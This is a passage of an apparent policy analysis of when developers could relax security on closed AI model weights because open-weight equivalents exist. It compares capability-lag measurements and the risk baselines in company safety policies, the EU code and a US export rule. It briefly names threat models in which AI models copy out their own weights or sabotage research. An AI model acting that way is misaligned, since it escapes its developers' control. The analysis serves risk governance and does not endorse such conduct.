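| Epoch AI | Overall | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| The Decoder, on a US government test | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
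| AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The two lags for GLM-5.2 in the CAISI rows come from the release dates of the closed models that it judged similar.

Epoch AI's four-month estimate of the lag corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the lag has not shrunk steadily. Individual scores are also uncertain. The range for Kimi K2.6, about 148 to 159, is wider than the 8-point gap. The lag also varies by task, even outside dangerous domains. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photos.

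AISI tested models on 70 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, up to expert work, with five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level. AISI also tested models on attacks against simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long series of steps by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been among the best at cyber even when it was new.

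Most closed models in the AISI comparison were 4 to 7 months older than their open-weight match. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence, because it has fewer networks than short tasks and can't always tell why a model got stuck. It probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't tune its setup for them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, so the gap of 4 to 7 months can't be assumed to hold for biology.

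A four-month lag doesn't mean that today's best closed model will have an open equivalent in four months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) points out that the lag is measured back from the open-weight model's score to when a closed model had reached the same level. On the index yaroslavvb uses, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. If closed models have made an unusually large jump in the meantime, the next match may take longer.

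Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest cyber gains AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI said that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag could not predict whether they would repeat these gains. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, provides a partial answer. In a joint preliminary test, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 at cyber but well below the leading closed models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It failed on all 41 tasks to produce an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, which is the most serious outcome. The leading closed models produced such an attack on 20 tasks on average.

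On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Whether Kimi K3 has "the same capability" depends on whether an attacker needs to succeed once or reliably. Unlike real networks, the simulated one has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attacker can't count on getting ten attempts.

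Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores. There seems to be no comparable public test of the model's ability in biology.

### Which developers could relax

A lag of several months means a leading developer's newest model will rarely have an open-weight equivalent. By the time an open-weight model catches up, the developer has usually released a better one, which gets the strictest security. The argument for relaxing security therefore applies mainly to older models and to developers behind the frontier.

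Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Epoch AI gives the model 143.4 on its Capabilities Index, eight points below Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released eleven months later. Someone who wanted a generally capable model would have little reason to steal Claude Opus 4 now. But before relaxing its security, Anthropic would need to show that open-weight models also match it at the weapons-related tasks that led to the protections. Relaxing security would save little if Claude Opus 4's weights were stored on the same protected systems as those of newer models.

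A developer behind the frontier, such as Alibaba, could at least make a case for relaxing security on a current model. Its closed model Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 in spring 2026, and Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher within three weeks of Qwen's release, although the difference is well within the margin of error. Leading developers could sometimes make the same case for their smaller, cheaper models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, for instance, scored 146.2, several points below Kimi K2.6.

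Biology may become an exception to the rule about the newest models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the OpenAI model was highly capable in biology, but that its changes from earlier models were mixed, with no distinct step up. If closed models stop improving at these tasks while open-weight ones keep getting better, even the newest closed model could have an open equivalent in biology. However, the tests may have become too easy to show differences between the best models, in which case the closed model may have a lead that they don't detect.

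What open-weight developers choose to publish also affects how often equivalents appear in dangerous domains. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so capable at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A delay that short barely changes the lag. Moonshot's filtering could change it more, since the company says it aims not to release weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. If other developers do the same, open-weight models could catch up on overall scores while staying behind on cyber capability.

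## Whether other developers' models belong in the risk baseline

Estimating what a stolen model adds to an attacker's abilities requires a baseline, which is the set of tools the analyst assumes the attacker already has. A fixed baseline includes only the tools available at a chosen past date, so later releases don't change it. A moving baseline includes whatever is available now, including open-weight models. The choice of baseline can determine whether premise 3 holds before anyone tests a model.

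Suppose a well-funded team has a 1% chance of building a particular weapon within a year using 2023 tools, a 4% chance using today's best open-weight model, and a 5% chance using a stolen closed model. (These numbers are invented.) The stolen model makes success five times as likely as under the fixed 2023 baseline, but a quarter more likely than under the moving baseline, which includes today's open models. A developer that uses the fixed baseline has to keep strong security however many open equivalents appear, while one that uses the moving baseline may be able to relax it.

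Companies have written both kinds of baseline into their safety policies, sometimes into the same document.

### Anthropic's rule from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed a model's safeguards to be relaxed if dangerous information became more widely available. But Anthropic excluded the effects of other companies' language models from this risk baseline, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". An open-weight model that taught a laboratory protocol therefore could not justify weaker security, even though the same protocol published in a journal could.

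This distinction makes no difference to an attacker, and it makes sense only as a rule about how developers influence each other. Suppose two companies hold closed models with the same dangerous ability, and each may count the other's model as part of the baseline. Each then relaxes its security because the other's model exists, even though attackers have neither. Open-weight models do not create this circularity, because attackers can get them, but Anthropic's rule excluded them too.

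The second version of the policy reopened the question in a footnote. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the footnote covers a rival that passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world. Because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

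The required safeguards include the security standard, so the footnote covers weight security. The footnote belongs to a clause under which the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. The clause also has Anthropic publish changes before they take effect, so a relaxation would presumably have been public.

The footnote makes more sense for misuse through a public service than for theft. If a rival sells access to a dangerous model without filters, people can misuse that model whether or not Anthropic filters its own. If the rival guards its weights badly, attackers gain nothing until somebody steals them. The footnote also covers a rival that is only on track to pass a threshold, so Anthropic could have lowered its security before attackers had an equivalent model. The case for using the footnote is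 clearest when a rival releases its weights openly, because the rival then has no weight security and attackers already have its model.

Anthropic used a fixed baseline to judge whether a model had crossed the weapons threshold. It compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumed that they had funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. The company conceded that this comparison is hard to make in practice, but it kept the 2023 date because it wanted to know how much risk the current generations of models were creating.

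Yet the test for the filters on Anthropic's public service used a moving baseline. It required that attackers be highly unlikely to get help that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophe "relative to other available tools", and it set no date for those tools. On a plain reading, they include open-weight models. So if an open-weight model had matched Claude Opus 4 on weapons tasks in late 2025, the filters' test would have become easier to pass. But Opus 4 would still have been over the threshold, so the security requirement would have stood unless Anthropic invoked the footnote.

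### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gave much more weight to rivals' behaviour. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if one paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic described its earlier policy as a commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, but that description omits the footnote.

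In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies do not. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or use measures that are "equally or more robust." For models that could help develop novel weapons of this kind, or largely automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry protect weights at roughly SL4.

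Under the current policy, an equivalent open-weight model gives Anthropic no reason to drop below its ASL-3 protections. Another developer's model can affect only whether Anthropic takes the expensive step from there to SL4, which it has not committed to taking alone anyway.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, but the policy is less definite. An appendix lists cases in which competitors affect Anthropic's commitments, and two of them involve delay. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a model that could automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until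 it matches their overall protection. The policy leaves other situations to Anthropic's judgement, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any of them.

The appendix also covers the case where a rival adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match. Anthropic would then make a significant effort to equal it, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so. A competitor's better security can therefore lead Anthropic to strengthen its own, but the appendix has no corresponding rule for weakening it.

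### Would an open equivalent satisfy the current wording?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for novel weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist whom the team would "otherwise" have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, a field with perhaps hundreds of such specialists worldwide, and a weapon that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A closed model that can replace the specialist in 2026 therefore crosses the threshold even if an open-weight model can do the same.

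Version 3.0 had no such date in this threshold; Anthropic added it in a May 2026 revision. The same revision removed the explicit comparison with 2023 from the threshold for known weapons, so it is unclear which baseline now applies to that threshold.

One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research is for AI progress to run at twice the rate the company would expect and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. If normal progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale each year, the doubled rate would be about 81-fold, or two years' progress in one. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the acceleration. Both comparison rates are for progress without significant help from AI, so an open-weight model that speeds up everyone's research does not raise the threshold.

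The recommendation on theft is harder to interpret. Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that attackers "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using the developers' products or stealing their weights, but does not specify the baseline for "more likely".

On a present-day reading, the comparison is between a world with the theft and the same world without it. Stealing a model hardly makes a thief more dangerous if they could have downloaded an equivalent one, so an open equivalent would satisfy the recommendation. The wording favours this reading because the recommendation concerns harm that happens "via theft", and the footnote about 2023 applies only to the threshold. A developer that could make the argument without SL4 would not need SL4, because Anthropic says only that the argument would "likely" require it.

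On a 2023 reading, the developer must compare the thief with someone who has only 2023 tools. This fits the policy's purpose better, because it would be odd to treat a model as dangerous for doing what 2023 models could not, and then treat its theft as harmless because other models can now do the same. The present-day reading would also excuse removing the filters from the public service once an open equivalent exists, since the same sentence covers use of the developer's products. Finally, Anthropic describes the security needed for novel weapons in terms of well-resourced attackers being unlikely to cause catastrophic harm with stolen or modified weights, with no comparison to other models.

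An open equivalent would therefore probably satisfy the sentence on theft, read alone, but not the recommendation as a whole. Anthropic wrote the recommendation for a world in which every leading developer follows it. In that world, nobody would publish the first model above the threshold, because the publisher could not argue that its users had become no more dangerous. The recommendation includes no instructions for other developers once somebody has published one. On the present-day reading, a single reckless release would remove every other developer's need for SL4.

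### Reporting risk that other models also pose

Anthropic addresses part of this problem through disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models, which must cover the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

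If the company judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve the report themselves, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision.

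These approvals probably would not apply to a cut in weight security. They govern decisions to "move forward", which most naturally means developing or deploying a model. A company that wants to spend less on guarding a model already in service isn't obviously moving forward. A weaker rule would apply instead. Once a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy departures, usually in a later report. It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but the baseline for measuring that increase is again unspecified. If Anthropic thinks marginal-risk arguments need its board's approval when they justify a new model, it is hard to see why they should need less when they justify weaker protection for an existing one.

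The rules have had some effect on disclosure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026), a blogger who often criticises Anthropic, reviews the company's August 2026 report. thezvi approves of the report covering both absolute and marginal risk, but objects that its main threats omit cyber risk. That omission matters for weight security because testers have measured the gap between open and closed models most directly in cyber.

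### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause much like Anthropic's old footnote. It lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework counts security controls as safeguards, so the clause also covers the security of model weights.

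Keeping safeguards more protective than the rival's is a sensible defence against a race to the bottom between closed developers. Two companies cannot each be more protective than the other, so they can't both use the clause to undercut each other. But this condition requires almost no security when the rival has published its weights, because any security is more protective than a public download. The remaining conditions are close to the argument for relaxing, with a public announcement added. Confirming that the landscape has changed corresponds to premise 2, and finding no meaningful increase in risk corresponds to premise 3.

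OpenAI combines this flexible clause with a fixed baseline. Its May 2026 governance framework uses 2021, before ChatGPT's release, as the reference point. A model can therefore remain over a threshold relative to 2021 while a rival's release lowers the requirement attached to that threshold.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. This argument is more about other developers' conduct than about what attackers can download, but an open-weight release is the extreme case of a developer not protecting its weights.

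Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, uses a baseline that changes as new tools become available. Meta looks for catastrophic outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools and resources. Once a capable open-weight model is among those tools, a new model with the same abilities may never count as dangerous enough to need the strictest protection. Meta's own open-weight releases can also become part of the baseline for its later closed models.

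| Policy | Baseline for dangerous capability | What another developer's model can do to weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Moving, but without other companies' language models | Nothing |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Online resources of 2023, for weapons | Let the company lower the requirement if the rival lacks equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Best AI models of 2023, for novel weapons | Leave ASL-3 in place, but perhaps weaken the case for SL4 |
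| OpenAI | Tools of 2021 | Let the company lower the requirement under four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No general cut-off date | Affect whether Google adopts some safeguards |
| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools and resources | Keep a new model below the threshold |

### Has a company ever lowered its security this way?

No company seems to have announced that it was lowering weight security because a rival had released an equivalent model. Anthropic's rewrite responded to a fear that careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on, but in July 2026 the company still said this situation "has not yet arisen".

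Anthropic did narrow its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 by excluding more insiders from the threats it covers, but it gave a different reason. According to the policy's change log, the danger at the weapons threshold comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought the few employees who could steal the weights did not change the risk much. For the threshold on automating entry-level research, its main worry was sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which generally does not depend on theft.

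This reasoning would also support relaxing security once an open-weight model gives those large numbers of people the same help. Anthropic has not drawn this conclusion, and instead plans to keep ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now.

Companies do not publish their security levels, so the lack of announcements is only weak evidence about what they do. OpenAI's clause would require it to disclose an adjustment. Under Meta's approach, a model that stays below the threshold because of existing tools would need no exemption, so Meta might have nothing to announce.

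### The dispute over the two baselines

One reason to keep rivals' models out of the baseline is that small increases in risk compound. Suppose ten successive open-weight models each make a catastrophic attack 20% more likely than it was with the tools available just before. If the baseline is updated after each release, no single release looks alarming, but together they make the attack about six times as likely (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). A fixed baseline shows the whole increase. This is a good reason for developers to report absolute risk and for governments to pay attention to it. It is a weaker reason to guard a closed model that matches the tenth release, because guarding it does not make the ten open models unavailable.

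A better argument for a fixed baseline concerns incentives. If publishing a dangerous model lowers everyone's security costs, closed developers have less reason to object when someone does it. A developer that publishes some models and sells access to others could loosen its own obligations by publishing. It might well take the saving on security into account, though it is very unlikely to give away an expensive model for that reason alone. Anthropic's footnote and OpenAI's clause apply only to other developers' models, so neither company can use them to loosen its obligations by publishing its own, but both still have less reason to object when others publish.

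A fixed baseline also becomes less useful over time. Every year more models exceed what people could do with the tools of 2023, until the comparison no longer distinguishes dangerous models from ordinary ones. A developer would then have to protect a ten-year-old model that everyone has surpassed as strictly as one that nobody can match. The comparison also becomes harder to run, because researchers can forbid volunteers in a trial to use new AI models but can't easily give them the internet as it was in 2023. A moving baseline is easier to reproduce, though someone has to repeat the tests whenever a strong open-weight model appears.

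Anthropic's main argument for taking rivals into account is that restraint by one company achieves little. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated rewriting Anthropic's safety policy, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

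This argument applies more strongly to pausing than to weight security. A company that stops training models while its rivals continue may soon have no leading model, whereas protecting weights well requires spending on staff and equipment and slows work somewhat, but lets the company keep competing. The competitive harm from security begins to resemble that of a pause only near the top of RAND's scale, where security restricts how and where a developer can train. Kaplan's point therefore gives some support to not adopting SL5 unilaterally, but very little to dropping protections that a company already has and can afford.

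Critics of the rewrite are mostly concerned with trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly but argues that it broke promises people had relied on, making future coordination between developers and governments harder. Nathan Calvin charged that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly decisions the company had made anyway, including the delay of Claude Mythos. Such decisions are evidence of restraint, but outsiders can't count on them in advance as they could on a rule.

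The same objection applies to any clause that lets a developer lower its security after a rival's release. The developer usually decides for itself whether the models are equivalent, and it saves money if it finds that they are. Even so, thezvi opposes rules that can never be loosened, because companies would then never dare to make them strict. He thinks the bar for loosening a rule should be high, especially when a company wants the change because of an event already under way. A rival's open release is such an event, which is a reason to write the conditions for relaxing security into the policy beforehand.

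Those conditions could limit the baseline to models whose weights other developers have already published. Developers of closed models could not then cite each other's models to justify weaker security, and no company could lower its own requirements by releasing a model. A developer that recklessly published a model could still lower the requirements for everyone else, but only for capabilities that attackers already had.

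## Legal exemptions tied to the best open-weight model

Regulators in Europe and the United States have each written a rule that exempts a closed model from some form of protection once it has fallen behind the best open-weight model. The two rules measure "behind" differently, so they give different results in several cases, including a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at hacking.

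### The exemption in the EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category intended for the most capable models. Article 55 requires these developers to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted to make such duties more concrete. The code is voluntary, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

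Commitment 6 of the code deals with theft, leaks and other unauthorised access. The wording here comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an unofficial copy hosted by a non-profit. A developer first has to state which attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders, including AI models that try to copy out their own weights, and non-state groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Such groups are close to RAND's description of the criminal gangs that SL3 should stop.

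The developer then has to adopt a long list of measures, or others that achieve the same objectives. The list includes a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption in storage and transit, background checks on staff with access, limits on how fast a model's output can leave, and regular simulated attacks.

A model is exempt from all of these requirements "if the model's capabilities are inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The developer of any other model must protect it, even after retiring it from service, until its weights become publicly available or the developer securely deletes them.

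The exemption is too broad for the argument behind it because it lifts all of Commitment 6, which covers sabotage as well as theft. Signatories must, for instance, check training data for signs of tampering and run models in isolated environments so that the models can't copy themselves elsewhere. A better open-weight model reduces the harm from theft, but it doesn't help a hospital or bank whose closed model someone has secretly altered. An exempt developer might keep the cheap measures voluntarily.

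An exempt model is still subject to the rest of the code. Its developer must assess the systemic risks, and the code lists vulnerability to theft as a possible source of them. Under Commitment 4, the developer may proceed with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If a model was behind the best open-weight model but its theft could still cause unacceptable harm, the developer would have to withhold it, adopt the security measures that the exemption waives, or reduce the risk in some other way.

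### Who decides that a model is inferior?

The code doesn't specify how to test whether a model is inferior or who decides, so in practice the developer would decide first. Before putting a model on the market, each signatory sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report that must describe the model's security measures. The AI Office would presumably ask about a blank entry. It can also ask for records of key decisions about risk. But signatories have no explicit duty to announce that they are using the exemption or to explain why a model qualifies.

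Under the code's glossary, a signatory comparing models for Commitment 6 compares a single version of one model with a single version of another, and both must be general-purpose models with systemic risk. A developer therefore can't cite the combined strengths of several open-weight models, even though an attacker could combine them, or point to a small specialised model that is good only at biology. A version of an open-weight model that somebody has trained further and uploaded probably counts, because the glossary treats such variants as versions of the same model.

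The glossary does not specify which version of the closed model to test. The sensible choice is the most capable version without safeguards, since a thief could remove any safeguards. Signatories also agree to interpret the code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which supports the same choice.

Elsewhere, the code sets much stricter rules for comparing models. A signatory may skip some duties, such as outside testing, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To do so, it must show that the model scores no higher, or only negligibly higher, than the reference model on tests of both general and dangerous capabilities. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its report. If the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

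The drafters could have attached a similar test to Commitment 6. They would have had to adapt it, because a signatory needs extensive information about a reference model, and developers of open-weight models don't always publish enough. But anyone can run the necessary capability tests on a model they can download.

### Origin, guidance and use

The drafters do not seem to have explained the exemption publicly. In their statement on the final version, the experts who chaired the work mention difficult trade-offs, but not this one. They say they wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 developers. But the Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years. Many of those models will be less capable than the best open-weight model. The exemption spares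 their developers the expense of strong security, which may have been the reason for it.

The chairs also asked the Commission to limit the systemic-risk category to frontier models. If it did, the exemption would rarely matter, because a model clearly less capable than an open-weight one would seldom be in the category.

There seems to be no official guidance on the word "inferior". In March 2025, in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the European Commission promised guidance on a different exemption, for models released under a free and open-source licence. That exemption relieves the developers of some open models of paperwork and does not affect how anyone secures a closed model.

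No developer appears to have announced that it relies on the exemption in Commitment 6. The closest case is the *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that includes the exemption. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it for a hypothetical developer. The template applies protection only to models whose capabilities are "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight ...". Read literally, this covers any model that matches even the weakest open-weight model, which is nearly every model. METR presumably meant the code's rule, but a developer that copied the sentence would commit itself to far more than the code requires.

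It is also early to expect examples. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce these rules only from August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

A developer that uses the exemption might still break the Act. According to the code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Article 55 makes no exception for models that lag behind an open-weight one, so the Commission could still find that a developer had protected such a model inadequately. But the developer would have a good argument, because adequacy presumably depends on the risk, and the Commission has endorsed a code under which an inferior model needs none of the listed measures.

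### The US export rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. The bureau, which is the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, would presume that applications for most destinations should be denied. Recipients based in the United States or 18 partner countries could get weights under an exception, but only if they had specified security measures in place. The rule did not tell developers how to guard weights inside the United States, but it is relevant because the bureau had to decide when a closed model stops being worth keeping from adversaries.

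The control, numbered 4E091, covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations. For a simple model, the bureau counts six operations per weight for each item of training data (a token, in the case of a language model). A language model with a trillion weights would therefore reach the limit after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

The bureau exempted two groups of models. The first was models with published weights, along with modified versions of them if the extra training stayed below a set amount. The second was closed models less advanced than the most advanced published model.

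The bureau describes that second group in two ways. In its introduction, it refers to closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", with the government's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the Department of Energy deciding which these are. That is a test of capability. The text of the control itself, which would presumably prevail in a dispute, compares training compute, the number of operations used in training, in three steps:

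1. Find the most capable published model, using a combination of widely used tests.
2. Work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
3. Exclude any closed model that took fewer operations than that.

The exemption thus depends on how a closed model's training compute compares with the compute needed to match the best open-weight model. It does not depend on tests of the closed model's own capabilities. Suppose (with invented figures) that matching the best open-weight model would take 3 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would need no licence and one trained with 4 × 10^26 would, even if the first scored higher on every test.

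The limit would rise whenever someone published the weights of a more capable model that took more compute to match. It started at 10^26 operations because the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more. To give exporters certainty, the bureau added that the limit should not fall when training methods improve. The rule therefore becomes more lenient as methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability, a closed model trained with 2.9 × 10^26 operations could do what had previously taken 5.8 × 10^26. It would be much more capable than the best open-weight model in the example and still need no licence.

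### The bureau's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security chose training compute as its measure of capability because research shows that, for a given design, models trained with more compute tend to perform better. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they can tell in advance whether a model will need a licence. The bureau said it would consider better measures as they became available.

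Its reasoning for excluding weaker closed models is close to the argument for relaxing security. It wanted to reduce the economic burden on developers, and it reasoned that hostile actors would have "no incentive" to divert a closed model when they could download a more powerful one for free. It also expected increasingly powerful models to keep appearing abroad, which would make controls on models behind the frontier ineffective.

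"No incentive" is too strong unless the closed model is worse in every respect and no easier to run. The rule compares models on general tests, and a thief might want the closed model for something those tests hardly measure. The bureau justified its strict licensing of frontier models by pointing to the lasting danger of even a single theft, and that reasoning applies equally to a closed model that is behind on average but dangerous in one field.

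Exporters could classify their own models only if they relied on guidance from the bureau or technical opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise they could ask the bureau to decide. This is an advantage over the EU code, under which developers have no comparable outside opinion to rely on.

The exclusion was never tested in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the whole framework, replace it later and not enforce it in the meantime. Its stated objections, which were unrelated to open-weight models, were the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with countries that faced limits on buying chips.

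### The two rules applied to the same cases

| Case | EU code | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model equal to the best open-weight one | Must stay protected | Free only if its training compute is below the limit |
| Closed model behind overall but ahead in cyber | Unclear, but probably must stay protected | Free if its training compute is below the limit |
| Closed model trained with little compute but very capable | Must stay protected if it has systemic risk | Free, unless it learned largely from a bigger closed model |
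| Best open-weight model withdrawn | Exemption ends if no copy is left to download | No change |

The EU code exempts only models "inferior" to the best open-weight model, so an equally capable model stays protected. This gives a small margin of safety, but the wording doesn't require a large gap. A developer could point to a deficit of one or two points on some index, even though the uncertainty in such scores is often several times larger. The US rule could treat two equally capable closed models differently, exempting the one whose developer used compute more efficiently, although both would be equally useful to a thief.

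The EU code is hardest to apply to the model that is ahead in cyber but not overall, because "capabilities" could mean overall ability, which would exempt the model, or each dangerous ability separately, which would not. The second reading fits the code's purpose much better, since large-scale cyberattacks are one of the four systemic risks that every signatory has to consider. The result under the US rule is clear but wrong, because the rule has no separate test for hacking ability.

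The US rule also dealt poorly with very capable models that took little compute to train, because a model trained with less than 10^26 operations needed no licence however dangerous it was. The bureau did anticipate one way of making such models: distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. If a single closed model's unpublished outputs accounted for more than a tenth of the new model's training, the developer had to add the compute used to train the closed model and generate those outputs to the new model's total. The rule would therefore usually have required a licence for a small model distilled from a frontier model, but not for one that was small because its developer had discovered a better method.

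Under the EU code, such a model would not be inferior to any open-weight model, so the exemption would not apply. But Commitment 6 covers only models with systemic risk, and the Act does not presume systemic risk in models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. The Commission can still designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if it is capable enough.

The EU and US exemptions are worded differently, which matters if an open-weight model is withdrawn. The EU exemption requires a model whose weights "are" publicly available, while the US rule refers to the most advanced model that "has been" published. The US wording fits the security argument better, because people who have already downloaded the weights keep them after the official file is withdrawn. In practice, other sites would usually still host copies, so the EU exemption would continue to apply too. If those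 copies also disappeared, a European developer would have to restore full protection immediately, which would not undo any theft that had already happened. The developer would not get the six months that the code allows when a reference model loses its status.

The EU wording also doesn't specify who must have published the weights. If a thief stole a closed frontier model and posted it online, its weights would be publicly available for download. The developer would no longer have a duty to protect that model, and every signatory with an inferior model could claim the exemption.

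### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) has no such exemption. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights, but it lets them choose the level of security. A developer could therefore add a clause about open-weight equivalents to its framework. If that materially changed the framework, the developer would have to publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

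The "catastrophic risk" that SB 53 requires developers to address excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, such as in a textbook. The other source can't be a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), so developers must still address the risk from information that is otherwise available only from an open-weight model. Anthropic made the same distinction in 2023, when it excluded other companies' language models from its baseline.

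The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to have reasonable cybersecurity protection against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. It did not exempt models that lag behind open-weight ones. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's, so the final version probably treats open equivalents as California's does.

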